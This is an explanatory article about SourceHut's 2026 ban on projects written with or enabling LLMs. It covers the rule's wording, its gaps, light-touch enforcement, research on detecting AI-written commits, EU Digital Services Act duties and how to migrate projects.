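# SourceHut's 2026 ban on AI-assisted projects

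## What is SourceHut, and how did the change come about?

SourceHut is a small, paid platform where programmers store and develop open-source software. On August 27, 2026, its founder, Drew DeVault, announced that the terms of service would prohibit work made with large language models (LLMs) or other generative AI, as well as software that facilitates their use. The rule took effect for new projects on September 10.

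An LLM is an AI system that learns from large amounts of text and code and produces new text or code on request. Generative AI is the wider class, which also includes image generators. Many programmers now use these tools, so the rule excludes a common way of writing software. In the announcement, a blog post titled *Changes to SourceHut's terms of service regarding LLMs*, SourceHut listed some practical drawbacks of AI-built projects but described its reasons as "more about politics and ethics than anything else". Most hosting companies would avoid saying this, but SourceHut had done something similar before, and its unusual business made it possible.

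### What a code forge does

A code forge, or code host, is a web service that stores a project's source code and gives people tools to work on it together. Its core is the repository, which holds the program's files and a record of every change to them, including who made it and when. Most projects keep that record with a program called git. A forge also has a bug tracker, where each fault or request becomes a "ticket", and a way for outsiders to propose changes and for maintainers to review them.

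Most forges also offer continuous integration (CI), in which the host's machines build and test the program each time someone changes the code. Each CI run occupies a machine for as long as it lasts, whereas a repository mostly just takes up disk space, so one customer's CI habits can burden everybody else.

A project can have copies on several forges. The copy its maintainers officially develop is the upstream, and the others are mirrors. SourceHut's new rule treats upstreams and mirrors differently.

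### How SourceHut differs from other forges

On GitHub, the largest forge, a contributor copies the repository to their own account, edits the copy and files a "pull request" through the website. SourceHut uses an older method that Linux kernel developers still use. The contributor downloads the repository, records the change locally and runs the command git send-email, which emails the change to the project's mailing list as a "patch" listing the lines to remove and add. Reviewers reply by email, quoting the lines they object to, and the contributor sends a revised version. Once the maintainer is happy with the patch, they apply it to the repository. Contributors can do much of this without a SourceHut account.

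SourceHut says on its home page that it has no tracking or advertising, doesn't require JavaScript and has "No AI features whatsoever". All of the platform's own code is free software, which anyone may run, study, change and share, so anyone with a server can set up their own SourceHut. The company began charging for the service eight years ago but still calls it a "public alpha".

A SourceHut subscription costs €4, €8 or €12 a month before tax, or the same figures in US dollars. The pricing page labels the three tiers for "amateur", "typical" and "professional" hackers. All three provide the same service, and SourceHut trusts customers to pick the one that suits their means. It also grants financial aid to people who cannot afford any of them, without asking for proof. In 2022, it gave aid to 81 users and turned down no one who asked.

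During the alpha, only CI and the hosted chat service require payment. The CI requirement dates from about 2021. In *Please stop externalizing your costs directly into my face*, a post on a personal blog, DeVault (2025) explained that SourceHut introduced it because people were using the free build machines to mine cryptocurrency.

SourceHut's prices had been $2, $5 and $10 since 2018. In *Proposed price increases for SourceHut*, DeVault (2025) estimated that inflation had cut their value by 30% and asked users to comment on a proposed increase before the company finalized it. The new prices applied to new customers by February 2026. Existing customers kept their old rate, and SourceHut added a button for those who wanted to pay more.

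### Users, revenue and staff

As of July 2026, the most recent annual accounts on SourceHut's blog covered 2022. In May 2026, DeVault was still planning to write the next annual report.

*SourceHut's 2022 Financial report* (DeVault, 2023) lists total revenue of $505,307, of which only $132,227 came from subscriptions to the forge. Most of the rest, $367,810, came from consulting, which staff did on the side and which had to produce free software. The company kept about $172,600 after expenses and taxes.

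The forge had 35,877 registered users in March 2023, of whom very probably 3,885 were paying. DeVault gives the number of paying users as 5,651 and also as about 11% of the total, but 5,651 would be nearly 16%. The report's table of active subscriptions adds up to 3,885, which is 11%. At the prices then in force, those subscriptions would bring in about $11,200 a month, close to the $11,000 that DeVault reports. The average subscriber was paying a little under $3 a month.

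That left the forge with a small monthly profit of around $2,000, before any consulting income, after it paid three staff a base salary of $2,500 a month each and about $1,400 in running costs. DeVault expected consulting to shrink considerably in 2023, which suggests that subscriptions have had to cover more of the costs since. In December 2025 he still described the company as "profitable and sustainable", with staff on a standard €2,800 a month, below market rates.

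SourceHut has a small staff. When *What's cooking on SourceHut?* (DeVault and Hoffmann, 2024) resumed the company's regular updates, the staff consisted of DeVault and the developer Conrad Hoffmann. The same two were still writing the updates in 2026 and thanking volunteers for much of the other work. *What's cooking on SourceHut?* (DeVault and Hoffmann, 2026) describes their work that spring. DeVault prepared a joint application with other open-source forges for EU funding, reviewed code, answered support requests and did the taxes. Hoffmann dealt with waves of denial-of-service attacks, which flood a site with traffic to knock it offline, and then with a spam campaign that created over 300 fake accounts in a month. Anything that adds to this workload is a bigger problem for SourceHut than it would be for GitHub.

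The company began as an American business. By October 2022 it had incorporated in the Netherlands, where it now has its address, and it has been winding down the US business since. In May 2026, the last customers had not yet moved to the European billing system.

SourceHut has no advertisers to please and sells no AI product, but it depends on subscribers, so telling some of them to leave under the AI rule directly costs it money. The amount is hard to guess because the announcement contains no estimate of how many customers or projects the rule affects.

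### Earlier rules on ethical grounds

SourceHut has limited what outsiders may do with its data since its first terms of service in 2018. Those terms let people use automated tools to collect public information from the site for archives or open-access research, but barred them from using it "for recruiting, solicitation, or profit". The clause predates the LLM boom by several years and was obviously aimed at recruiters and marketers.

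By the spring of 2025, crawlers (programs that download web pages in bulk) gathering training data for LLMs were causing outages at SourceHut. That April, DeVault (2025) published a draft of a stricter clause in *You cannot have our user's data*. Under the draft, a crawler had to obey the site's robots.txt file (a standard file of instructions for automated visitors), identify its operators with contact details, and make requests slowly enough not to affect other users. It could collect data only for search engines, open-access research or archiving. Using the data to train machine learning models required explicit permission.

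DeVault's argument for the clause was more about who was entitled to the data than about server load. DeVault reasoned that users had put their code on SourceHut for other people who use and contribute to open source, so AI companies had no claim to collect it in bulk. Nor would SourceHut sell them access, since in DeVault's view the data belonged to the users. DeVault also rejected the practical counterargument that a well-optimised site should cope with the traffic, or that hosts should offer AI companies a more efficient way to fetch the data, calling much of this victim blaming and doubting that the companies would pay for such an arrangement while crawling cost them so little.

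The clause was in the terms by April 2026, months before SourceHut restricted its customers' use of LLMs. The adopted version is slightly stricter than the draft. It bans collecting data for "the training of a machine learning model" and drops the draft's mention of permission from staff.

The closer precedent for the 2026 rule is the ban on cryptocurrency projects, because it restricted what customers themselves could host. DeVault (2022) announced it on October 31, 2022, in *SourceHut terms of service updates, cryptocurrency-related projects to be removed*. DeVault argued that people mostly used cryptocurrency for get-rich-quick schemes and crime, including ransomware and sanctions evasion, that the schemes preyed on people in economic hardship, and that the technology wasted energy and hardware. Hosting such projects, DeVault added, exposed new victims to the scams and damaged SourceHut's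 reputation. The ban also covered blockchains, the shared ledgers on which cryptocurrencies run. DeVault conceded that the basic idea of a blockchain might be useful but thought that most projects marketed with the word "blockchain" had the same problems.

Affected projects had two months, until January 1, 2023, to move elsewhere. Anyone who thought their project was free of these problems could ask permission to host it or appeal its removal. Projects that merely asked for donations in cryptocurrency could stay, though DeVault strongly discouraged this. SourceHut took the same view of its own payments. When it began taking euros in July 2025, DeVault (2025) noted that the company had considered cryptocurrency and decided against it.

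The 2026 ban repeats much of SourceHut's 2022 approach. In both years, SourceHut set a broad prohibition, cited harm to people who have never heard of SourceHut among its reasons, and let staff decide on exceptions. By October 2022, it had banned only two users in its history, not counting spammers and miners.

But the earlier ban on cryptocurrency projects was easier to defend and apply. DeVault saw "few to no legitimate use-cases" for cryptocurrency, whereas SourceHut acknowledged in its 2026 announcement that LLMs find real bugs and that many programmers get good results from them. A cryptocurrency project is also generally recognisable from its description, while code written with an LLM may look like any other code.

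### The summer of 2026

The immediate prompt came from Codeberg, a forge run by a non-profit association in Berlin. Its members voted in July on whether to prohibit "vibe-coded" projects. Vibe coding means having an LLM write most of a program while the person in charge reads little of the code. Greshake Tzovaras, Richter and Zijl (2026), in *Protecting our FLOSS commons from LLMs*, reported on July 23 that voting had closed the day before, with 358 members in favour, 144 against and 14 abstaining. ("FLOSS" stands for free/libre and open-source software.)

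DeVault opened SourceHut's announcement with Codeberg's decision and wrote that SourceHut had also been considering limits "for some time". In the week before the announcement, the company asked its users on a mailing list about "limiting or prohibiting" LLMs and other generative AI on the platform. It had also put a proposal to its users before the price rise nine months earlier.

DeVault described the conversation as civil, with thoughtful opinions on both sides, and said the community "broadly has strong support for restrictions". The announcement links to the thread but doesn't summarize the arguments or give a tally, so the claim of strong support is the staff's impression of a discussion among users who chose to join in that week. The claim may well be accurate, since a platform that advertises having no AI features presumably attracts people who like that. Still, "restrictions" could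 mean anything from a labelling requirement to a complete ban, and support for a labelling requirement is weak evidence of support for a ban.

DeVault did not rely heavily on it, and wrote that "ultimately this decision was made by staff". This is the clearest difference from Codeberg, where the association's members voted and the vote count is public. SourceHut's users are customers. They had no vote, though they could argue on the mailing list and can move their projects elsewhere.

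The August 27 post gave two weeks' notice, the minimum SourceHut's terms allow for changes. SourceHut's rule took effect on September 10, which was 50 days after Codeberg's vote.

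## What do the new terms prohibit and allow?

The new rule is one line in the list of prohibited content in SourceHut's terms of service. It covers "original content written with or which facilitates the use of LLMs" and then adds "other generative AI technologies". The August 27 announcement explains how staff intend to interpret that line and gives some examples.

Users agree to the terms, and the blog post is only guidance. This distinction matters less than it would elsewhere, because the terms give users little protection. As of April 2026, they allowed SourceHut to disable an account "without notice at any time, temporarily or permanently, for any reason", so a customer who found a loophole in the new line in the terms couldn't use it to make SourceHut host them. Users mainly need to know how SourceHut's very small staff will read that line, and the blog post is the best evidence of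 that.

### One clause, two prohibitions

The first half of the clause covers how content is made, and the second half covers what it does. The clause prohibits a card game that has nothing to do with AI if its author wrote part of it with an LLM. It also prohibits a chatbot program written entirely by hand.

SourceHut's April 2026 terms defined "content" broadly, as anything its services display, "including but not limited to text, source code, images, data". The company announced no change to that definition in August. It specified that the ban on AI assistance applies to "source code, assets, tickets, emails, and so on". Assets are the parts of a program that aren't code, such as icons and sound effects. An LLM-written bug report or an AI-generated logo therefore breaks the rule even if humans wrote all of the project's code. Nothing in the wording exempts SourceHut's private repositories.

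The phrase "written with" covers even small amounts of AI use. SourceHut explained that people may not use generative AI "to produce or assist with the production of" any of this material, and it gave no minimum share, so one LLM-written function in a program of 50,000 lines would violate the terms. Codeberg prohibits only projects that "mostly consist of code written by" generative AI, according to OMG! Ubuntu's *Codeberg bans AI generated code* (2026).

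Labelling AI-written code doesn't exempt a project from the ban, even if the code is only one function. SourceHut also bans malware, but it lets people host malware source code if they add "obvious disclaimers" about the risks. Those disclaimers protect readers who might run the malware by accident. A label on AI-written code wouldn't resolve SourceHut's objection, which is to people using the AI tools at all.

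The phrase "facilitates the use of" is less clear. Taken literally, it could cover an operating system, a web browser or a library for sending web requests, since all of them make it easier to use an LLM. In the announcement, SourceHut described the target more narrowly, as software that "contains generative AI features or directly enables the use of generative AI". That clearly includes a chat client, a program for running models at home, an email program with a button that drafts replies, and a coding agent, which is an LLM-based program that edits files, runs tests and commits code with little supervision. The library for sending web requests is presumably allowed, because it does not directly enable the use of AI.

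The terms still leave many cases unclear. A researcher might write a program that measures how often LLMs give wrong answers. The program has to call the models, so it arguably enables their use, even if the researcher wants to discourage it. A project might also include a file of instructions for any coding agent its users run. A person can write such a file by hand, but its only purpose is to make an agent work better.

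The older line on cryptocurrency is broader in this respect because it bans content "related to" the technology, which would include an essay attacking Bitcoin. An essay attacking LLMs or a tool for blocking AI crawlers doesn't facilitate anything, so a human author can host either. SourceHut has applied the cryptocurrency line more narrowly than its wording suggests, for example by tolerating requests for donations, and staff will probably read the AI line with similar flexibility.

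The phrase "other generative AI technologies" covers tools that produce images, sound or video, but not machine learning that only sorts or predicts, such as a typical spam filter. Some software is hard to classify. Meilisearch, an open-source search engine, advertises "AI-powered hybrid search", which typically uses a model to turn text into numbers that represent its meaning, then looks for similar numbers. The model may be closely related to an LLM, but it doesn't write anything for the user.

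The clause treats all models alike, with no exception for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run on their own hardware. SourceHut complained in the announcement that LLMs are proprietary and that private corporations control them. That complaint applies less to a model running on a programmer's own computer, but the company had other complaints too.

The April terms still allow automated accounts as long as a human registered them, so a bot that updates version numbers with a fixed script can keep running. A coding agent could also have an account, but it couldn't use it to publish code it had written.

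### Mirrors and the Linux examples

SourceHut wrote that it chose the word "original" to allow "mirrors of major codebases that may have more lenient LLM policies". Open-source developers constantly copy and build on each other's code, and a growing share of that code is AI-assisted. Without an exception for copies, many people who never use an LLM would break the rule by hosting code that someone else wrote with one.

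Its main example was Linux, whose developers accept AI-assisted code under their own policy. Kernel developers usually work in a "tree", a copy of the kernel's source code that includes their own changes. A Linux contributor may keep a personal tree on SourceHut and prepare patches there.

The kernel also has subsystems, such as the code for a type of file system or a family of devices, each with its own maintainers and often its own mailing list. A subsystem may have its official tree and mailing list on SourceHut if its internal policy on LLMs matches SourceHut's. Its maintainers don't have to worry about AI-assisted code elsewhere in the kernel, even though their tree includes it. But Linux as a whole could not make SourceHut its upstream. Whether a repository's files are acceptable therefore depends on whether people develop them in that repository.

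SourceHut has not defined "original", and it uses the word in two senses in its announcement. In the passage about Linux, "original" distinguishes a project's own work from a copy of someone else's. Later, SourceHut tells people who consult an LLM privately to "write original code", meaning code that a person wrote. The word can't have that second meaning in the clause, because "original content written with LLMs" would then be a contradiction.

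The first meaning works for Linux but leaves a loophole for small projects. A developer could move an AI-assisted program to GitHub, declare GitHub the upstream and keep the SourceHut copy as a mirror, which SourceHut allows. But SourceHut spoke of "major codebases", which suggests that it was thinking of other people's large projects, not a developer's own program. Staff would probably object to the mirror, because otherwise anyone could satisfy the rule by changing a sentence in the README, the introductory file that most projects display on their front page.

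The new line could have avoided this problem by prohibiting AI-assisted work under the heading of "your content", which the April terms already defined as content that a user created or owns. That would clearly have prohibited the developer's GitHub mirror, and a mirror of Linux would have been allowed. DeVault had also revised the section on content rights in 2022 to deal with mirrors, where the person uploading the code doesn't own the copyright.

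It is also unclear whether someone may mirror AI software. Grammatically, "original" applies to both halves of the clause, so a copy of someone else's chatbot would be acceptable. But SourceHut made no exception for mirrors when it wrote that software with generative AI features "is not welcome".

The terms also leave a gap around continuous integration. They list prohibited content and prohibited uses separately. Cryptocurrency is on both lists, since the second bans mining, but the AI rule is only on the first. SourceHut lets customers run build jobs without uploading the code to a repository there, so a customer could use the build machines for an AI-assisted project hosted elsewhere. The wording doesn't clearly forbid this, although staff would have good reason to dislike it, since they have complained about how much build time such projects use.

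### Private use of an LLM

SourceHut discourages private use of LLMs but does not prohibit it. Its examples are asking a model questions, having it review one's work and using it for security analysis. A person must then write the code that goes to SourceHut. A programmer could discuss a design with a chatbot all day under these rules, but accepting even one generated line would break them.

Some projects are stricter than SourceHut. The maintainers of stb, a collection of small libraries for the C programming language, refuse even human-written code and bug reports that AI has "reviewed or analyzed", according to Open Source Says No, an online catalogue of projects' AI policies. SourceHut's terms are easier to follow, and they let projects benefit when LLMs find bugs.

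Advice can be hard to separate from authorship, though. If a model reviews a function and reports that it crashes on empty input, the programmer can work out a fix alone. But models usually provide the corrected code too. A programmer who reads it and types the same thing has arguably copied it, yet there may be only one sensible way to write a one-line fix. Afterwards, no one, including the programmer, could tell whether the fix was copied. The private-use rule is probably best understood as a request that programmers do their own thinking and typing, and small fixes are unlikely to cause trouble.

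### New and existing projects

New projects have to follow the rule from the start, but an existing project with AI-assisted code may stay if it adopts policies consistent with the terms for future development. Its maintainers don't have to find and rewrite the old code. SourceHut promised "no retroactive enforcement" and said it would act against users who shame or harass people for having used AI. Projects that want to keep using AI have to move to another host, but there is no fixed deadline.

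This arrangement suits a project that used AI in the past and can stop, but it does not help a project that is itself an AI tool. An AI chat client from 2024 would still be an AI tool even if its developer wrote all future code by hand. SourceHut offered no separate terms for such software, so the developer would have to remove the AI features, leave or obtain an exception.

SourceHut said it would judge possible violations case by case and was "open to making exceptions". It gave no criteria and did not explain how to request an exception. In 2022, DeVault told owners of cryptocurrency projects to contact support, and support is presumably still the right place to ask.

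### Common cases

The table below applies the rule to situations programmers are likely to face. "Stated" means SourceHut addressed the situation in its announcement. "Inferred" means the answer is an interpretation of the clause and SourceHut's explanations, and staff might disagree with it.

| Case | Result | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| A new program in which an LLM wrote a few functions | Prohibited | Stated |
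| An LLM in the editor that completes lines of code | Prohibited | Inferred |
| A README that an LLM proofread | Allowed if the model only points out mistakes; probably prohibited if the author pastes in its corrected text | Inferred |
| A machine-translated bug report | Prohibited if an LLM translated it; unclear for dedicated translation software | Inferred |
| A hand-written editor plugin that calls a model | Prohibited | Stated |
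| Code written with an open-weight model on the author's own computer | Prohibited | Inferred |
| An AI-assisted patch from an outside contributor | Prohibited, but the maintainer's duty to check is unclear | Inferred |
| A bundled third-party library that contains AI-assisted code | Probably allowed | Inferred |
| A bug that an LLM found and a person fixed by hand | Allowed but discouraged | Stated |
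| An existing project with older AI-assisted code | Allowed if future work follows the rule | Stated |
| An author's own mirror of an AI-assisted project | Probably prohibited | Inferred |

Programmers often copy a library's source code into their own repository so that the program will build without a download. If SourceHut doesn't hold a subsystem's maintainers responsible for the rest of Linux, it would be odd to hold a programmer responsible for a bundled library that other people wrote. But this reasoning applies only to the ban on AI-assisted writing. If the library connects the program to an LLM, the program has a generative AI feature, which the other half of the clause covers.

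Whether the terms allow autocompletion depends on the software. Editors have long suggested the names of functions and variables by looking them up in the project's code, without generative AI. Newer tools use an LLM to propose whole lines or blocks. Accepting such a proposal clearly counts as AI assisting "with the production of source code", so the table marks it as prohibited. But an editor can show both kinds of suggestion in the same menu, and a programmer may not know which is which. SourceHut named no products, whereas Open Source Says No quotes bans from Meilisearch and the browser engine Servo that mention Copilot, GitHub's coding assistant, which many people use for autocompletion.

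At least one user has already left SourceHut over uncertainty about uses such as proofreading. In *Goodbye SourceHut*, Hårek described using LLMs for grunt work, planning migrations and proofreading prose. Planning seems to be permitted as private use, but proofreading may or may not be. Hårek, who had recommended SourceHut for years, recognized that some of this was within the rules but did not want to "second-guess where the line is" with every upload. SourceHut may not mind losing someone who intends to keep using LLMs, but the same uncertainty affects people who would happily comply if they knew how.

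A strict reading seems hardest to defend for translation. Someone who speaks little English may find a serious bug and use an LLM to describe it in English. SourceHut lists tickets as covered material and the LLM produced the text, so the report breaks the rule, even though every fact came from a person. Dedicated translation services are harder to classify because they also produce new text with neural networks, but people don't usually mean them when they talk about generative AI.

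Fyra Labs, an open-source software group, explicitly exempts translation from its own LLM policy to avoid unintended harm, Lea wrote in *Fyra Labs & LLMs*. SourceHut could add the same exemption in one sentence. Its willingness to make exceptions is not much help here, because a newcomer reporting a single bug is unlikely to know the rule exists, let alone write to support first.

The April terms define a "user" as anyone who accesses the services, so the rules nominally apply even to contributors without an account, but SourceHut has no account to close if those contributors break them. The maintainer who applies the patch does have an account, and under the terms is responsible for "any activity performed with it". Read strictly, this would make maintainers responsible for every AI-assisted patch they accept, even if the contributor didn't disclose the use of AI.

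SourceHut probably doesn't intend to penalize maintainers who unknowingly accept AI-assisted patches. It threatened to suspend only people who lie about their use of AI or mislead staff, and a deceived maintainer has done neither. But the company did not say whether maintainers must ask contributors about AI, or what they should do if they learn the truth a year after applying a patch, when other code depends on it. The obvious precaution is to ban AI-assisted patches in the project's contribution guidelines and reject any patch whose author admits to using an LLM. A maintainer who knowingly accepts one because the code is good can't claim to have been deceived, and the rule makes no exception for good code.

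## How is the rule enforced, and what must affected projects do?

In its August announcement, SourceHut promised to enforce the rule with a "light touch". It ruled out automated tools for detecting AI use and said staff would not go out of their way to find people who hide it. Staff will consider each possible violation individually. If they discover that someone lied to or misled them about using AI, they will suspend that person's account.

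SourceHut's announced penalty, losing the account, is for programmers who deny using AI and get caught. A programmer who admits that an LLM wrote half of a new project has still broken the terms, but SourceHut intends to treat such people "with patience and understanding" while they move elsewhere. It did not explain what happens to someone who openly admits using AI and then neither stops nor leaves, though its terms would let it close the account.

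The company compared this approach to its financial aid, which it grants without asking for evidence, but violations of the AI rule matter more to other customers. If someone lies about their income, SourceHut loses a few euros a month and other customers have little reason to care. Some customers, though, will have chosen SourceHut partly because of its stance on AI, and they may be annoyed to find a project that obviously ignores the rule. SourceHut gave them no procedure for reporting such a project. Since the company promised to act against harassment over past AI use, a customer who suspects a violation would do better to email support than to accuse the project on its mailing list.

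The company's record suggests that suspensions will be rare. In October 2022, DeVault described closing an account as a last resort. SourceHut had banned two users by then. One had harassed maintainers and then ignored emails asking to discuss it, and the other had used the site to advocate the sexual abuse of children. But that count is four years old, and neither case required staff to work out how someone had written their code.

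Web and news searches on December 6, 2026 found no suspension under the AI rule, no published exception and no further clarification. In mid-November SourceHut was still featuring the August 27 announcement on its home page, so it had probably not blogged about the subject again. Staff may have settled cases by email or on a mailing list, where a search could easily miss them. The lack of public cases is also weak evidence about compliance, because a host that doesn't look for violations would have few to report after three months, whether or not projects complied.

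### Could SourceHut detect AI-written code?

SourceHut cited trust as its reason for refusing to use AI detectors. The decision also makes sense technically, because current detectors make too many mistakes to justify closing anyone's account.

The test closest to SourceHut's situation used real open-source projects. For *Agent or Human?*, Horikawa, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 7.8 million commits (recorded changes to a project) from 1,226 GitHub repositories. Some commits carried signs that one of five coding agents, including Claude Code, GitHub Copilot and Cursor, had made them. The researchers removed those signs, trained detectors to tell the agents' commits from everyone else's, and tested them on repositories the detectors had not seen. Agents had made 5.9% of the commits in the test. The most precise detector caught about half of these, but only a third of the commits it flagged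 were by agents. Those figures imply that it wrongly flagged about 6% of the human commits. These errors made up most of its flags because there were 16 times as many human commits as agent commits.

The detector may be somewhat better than this. The study counted a commit as human if it had no recognized sign of AI or an ordinary bot, so some apparent false alarms may have come from people who used an agent and removed the label. The researchers could not tell which, and SourceHut's staff would have the same problem.

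The detectors relied mainly on the length of the commit message, the note in which a programmer describes a change. In a typical repository, Claude Code's median message had 73 words, while the human median was 10. The code was much less informative. When the researchers compared Claude Code's commits with human commits of similar size and gave the detector only the code, it scored 0.533, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A programmer could therefore remove most of the evidence of AI use by writing short messages. Programmers who write long messages without AI would look suspicious, which is a particular problem for SourceHut because projects that review patches by email often expect detailed messages.

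Horikawa and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol to judge a sample of 4,000 commits, and it did about as well as the simpler statistical methods. At the proportions of AI and human commits found in real projects, roughly 85% of the commits it flagged would have been human. New tools are also harder to detect. When the researchers left Claude Code out of the training data, the best overall detector scored only 0.524 on Claude Code's commits.

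Detectors that read whole files do better, at least when an LLM wrote the whole file. In *From Tokens to Files*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained two variants of a small language model, one on human-written code and the other on code from four recent LLMs, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6. Their detector compares how probable each piece of a file is under the two variants, then combines the results into a score for the file. With the threshold set to wrongly flag 1% of human files, the best version caught 48% of the files containing AI-written code, averaged over six kinds of test.

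The average combines very different scores. On files that an LLM had written from scratch, this version scored between 83 and 91 out of 100 on a measure that combines both kinds of error. On files where an LLM had filled gaps in human code, it scored 50, compared with 40 for labelling every file human. SourceHut's rule sets no minimum share of AI-written code, so it also covers these mixed files, which the detector mostly misses.

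Editing can make detection even harder. When Xu and colleagues left comments out of the calculation, the catch rate of a simpler version of their detector fell from 47% to 21%. Comments are notes to human readers that the computer ignores, so anyone can delete or rewrite them without affecting the program. The detectors in *Droid* (2025) also tended to do worse as more of the original human code remained in a file. When those detectors misclassified AI code designed to evade them, they mostly labeled it as human-written.

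Error rates also depend on the programming language. *Droid*'s detectors had particular trouble with JavaScript, one of the most widely used languages. Xu and colleagues reported an overall false-alarm rate below 1% on 19,445 files from repositories created before 2022, but the worst language had about ten times the overall rate. They warn that a single threshold disadvantages people who write in less common languages. SourceHut invites visitors to its home page to discover "esoteric programming languages", so this probably affects its customers.

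A low error rate per file can also produce a high error rate per project. If the rate were 1% per file and errors were independent, a 100-file project written entirely by humans would have a 63% chance of at least one false alarm. Errors within a project probably cluster, which would lower that figure, but staff would still have to investigate many innocent projects.

Even a much better detector would wrongly accuse many people. Suppose a forge has 1,000 projects, 200 of them AI-assisted, and a detector catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. These numbers are invented and favor the detector. It would correctly flag 180 projects and wrongly flag 40, so about 18% of the flagged projects would be human-written. It would also miss 20 projects that broke the rule.

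The result depends heavily on how common AI use is. If only 50 of the 1,000 projects were AI-assisted, the same detector would catch 45 of them and wrongly flag about 48 others, so more than half of the flagged projects would not be AI-assisted. If the rule persuades most people to comply, a flag from any detector therefore becomes weaker evidence that a project broke it. SourceHut could treat a flag as a reason to ask questions and not as proof, but its very small staff would then have to question the honesty of dozens of maintainers who had told the truth.

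### Labels that coding agents leave

Coding agents often leave a record of their use in commit messages. Claude Code, for example, normally adds a line naming Claude as a co-author. The data for *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) include 7.8 million such commits, by 185,517 people over 13 months. Anyone with a copy of a repository can search for these lines with a single command, and a match is much better evidence of AI use than a detector's score.

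The absence of a label proves little, however. In *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, Khosravani and Mockus (2026) searched more than 180 million repositories for several kinds of trace that AI tools leave. In data up to the autumn of 2025, they identified 850,157 commits by Claude Code, but looking up Claude's own account would have found only 3.3% of them. Most of the others were under a human's name, with the label in the commit message. Some tools left almost nothing in the commits. In a snapshot from December 2024, they found instruction files for the AI editor Cursor in 28,909 projects but no commits they could attribute to it.

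Instruction files are a useful clue to AI use, but they do not show who wrote the code. *A Dataset of Agentic AI Coding Tool Configurations* (2026) covers 4,738 repositories with configuration files for AI coding tools. Of these, 3,392 also had commits with an AI label, and the other 28% had none. Their developers may have turned the labels off, used tools that don't add them, or made little use of the tools.

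Programmers can easily turn the labels off. *Agentic Much?* (2026) reports that Claude Code has a setting for this, and Horikawa and colleagues found a similar one in Cursor. They also noted that Visual Studio Code, a popular editor, changed its default for naming Copilot as a co-author in three consecutive releases. Two programmers who use Copilot in the same way could therefore leave different records if they have different versions of the editor.

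If SourceHut's staff happened to see a recent AI label in a new project, they would have good reason to contact its owner. They would still need to check the commit's date and origin, because the rule exempts older work and allows some mirrors. A systematic search for labels would take little effort and be fairly accurate, but it would break the promise not to use automated detection.

The ban also gives people a reason to remove this evidence. Until September 10, an AI label had no consequences for a SourceHut user. Since then, a label on new work has amounted to admitting a violation, so anyone who wants to keep using an agent there has an incentive to turn the label off. Horikawa and colleagues conclude that only disclosure can identify which commits an agent wrote. The rule may leave SourceHut users who want to avoid AI-written code with less of it to avoid but fewer ways to recognize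 it.

### What can an honour rule achieve?

Rules like this can work without much enforcement if their main purpose is to influence what people consider acceptable. Petridis (2026) makes this argument about AI policies in open-source projects such as the GNOME desktop in *The GNOME LLM Policy That I Want*, saying that the point of such statements is "shaping social norms". SourceHut seems to have had a similar aim, since it wrote that it had "first and foremost" made its position clear and discussed suspension only afterwards.

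A clear position also affects where people start projects. Someone planning to build a program with a coding agent now knows that SourceHut doesn't want it and that they could lose their account if they're discovered years later, when the project has bug reports and a mailing list there. GitHub is an easy alternative, so they would gain only the chance to stay on SourceHut by lying, and most heavy AI users probably don't value that enough to bother. This is the best reason to expect the rule to work reasonably well, and it doesn't depend on detection.

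The incentive is weaker for people who already have projects on SourceHut, since moving takes work, and for those who use AI only a little. A programmer who occasionally accepts a suggestion from an LLM may not think of it as AI-assisted programming, or may assume that nobody minds, and so can break the rule for years without lying.

The rule mostly burdens honest users. Those who rely on AI and follow the rule have to change how they work or leave, as Hårek did, while anyone willing to hide their AI use can carry on. SourceHut could not avoid this entirely without the kind of surveillance it dislikes. An absence of visible AI use on the platform would therefore be poor evidence that the rule had worked.

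Case-by-case review will not always settle a suspicion of AI use. Horikawa and colleagues describe a dispute at an open-source media player, whose maintainer closed a proposed change as likely AI-generated. The change altered 95 files and added 8,770 lines, but it carried no agent label, and the contributor said they had used AI only for autocompletion. More than 240 people endorsed the maintainer's comment. The researchers concluded that the evidence didn't resolve the disagreement. On SourceHut, LLM autocompletion would probably break the rule too, so the contributor would already have admitted to a violation. But whether to suspend their account would depend on whether they had lied, and staff would have little evidence beyond their impression of the code and the person.

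### What EU law requires

The EU's Digital Services Act puts some limits on how SourceHut can handle such a case. The company is Dutch and stores material for its users, which makes it a provider of hosting services under the act. The act regulates how a host explains and applies its rules, but it does not stop the host from banning AI-assisted work.

Article 14 requires a provider's terms to describe any restrictions on users' content and the procedures and tools for enforcing them, including human review and automated decisions. The terms must be clear and easy to find, and the provider must tell users about significant changes. The provider must also apply its restrictions diligently, objectively and proportionately, with regard for users' fundamental rights.

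SourceHut emails its users before changing the terms, which should satisfy the duty to inform them. A blog post may not be an adequate place to explain enforcement, however. The April 2026 version of the terms listed prohibited content but did not describe how staff investigate a suspected violation or how a user can contest a decision. If the current version has the same gap, adding a few sentences from the announcement would fill much of it.

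Article 17 requires a host to give users a statement of reasons when it removes their content, blocks access to it or suspends their account because of illegal content or a breach of the terms. The host must provide the statement by the time the restriction takes effect. It must cover the facts behind the decision, the rule in question, why the content breaks that rule, any use of automated tools, and how to challenge the decision. Hosts don't have to do this for deceptive commercial content posted in bulk, so SourceHut can delete most spam without explanation.

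Small firms have to comply with Articles 14 and 17. The act does exempt companies with fewer than 50 staff and no more than €10 million in annual turnover or assets from several other duties, such as publishing yearly moderation reports and running a formal internal complaints system. SourceHut is far below those limits.

The April terms let SourceHut disable any account without advance notice, but if it suspends someone over AI use, it still has to explain why. "We think an LLM wrote this" would be a weak explanation, and adding a detector's score would not improve it much. Citing a commit label or the user's own contradictory statements would be far better. A user who gets no proper explanation can go to court or complain to the digital services regulator in their own EU country.

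An email asking a project to move probably does not trigger Article 17, because the project is still online and the account still works. The duty begins when SourceHut restricts something.

### How to move a project

SourceHut told projects that intend to keep using AI to leave "at your earliest convenience", but set no deadline. It wants their owners to have a workable migration plan as soon as possible, and it offers to help them make one or to give them more time. This is more lenient than the two months it gave cryptocurrency projects, but it is also vaguer, because maintainers don't know how long they can spend planning before SourceHut loses patience.

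The first step is to export the data. SourceHut recommends hut, a command-line program for managing a SourceHut account. The "hut export" command copies all of the user's data by default, according to the manual page published by Arch Linux. The user can also choose particular services or a single item, such as one bug tracker. The "hut import" command loads the data into an account on another SourceHut installation. Under the April terms, anyone who can't use hut could email support to request an archive, which might take up to two weeks. It would be sensible to make a copy before any dispute with staff.

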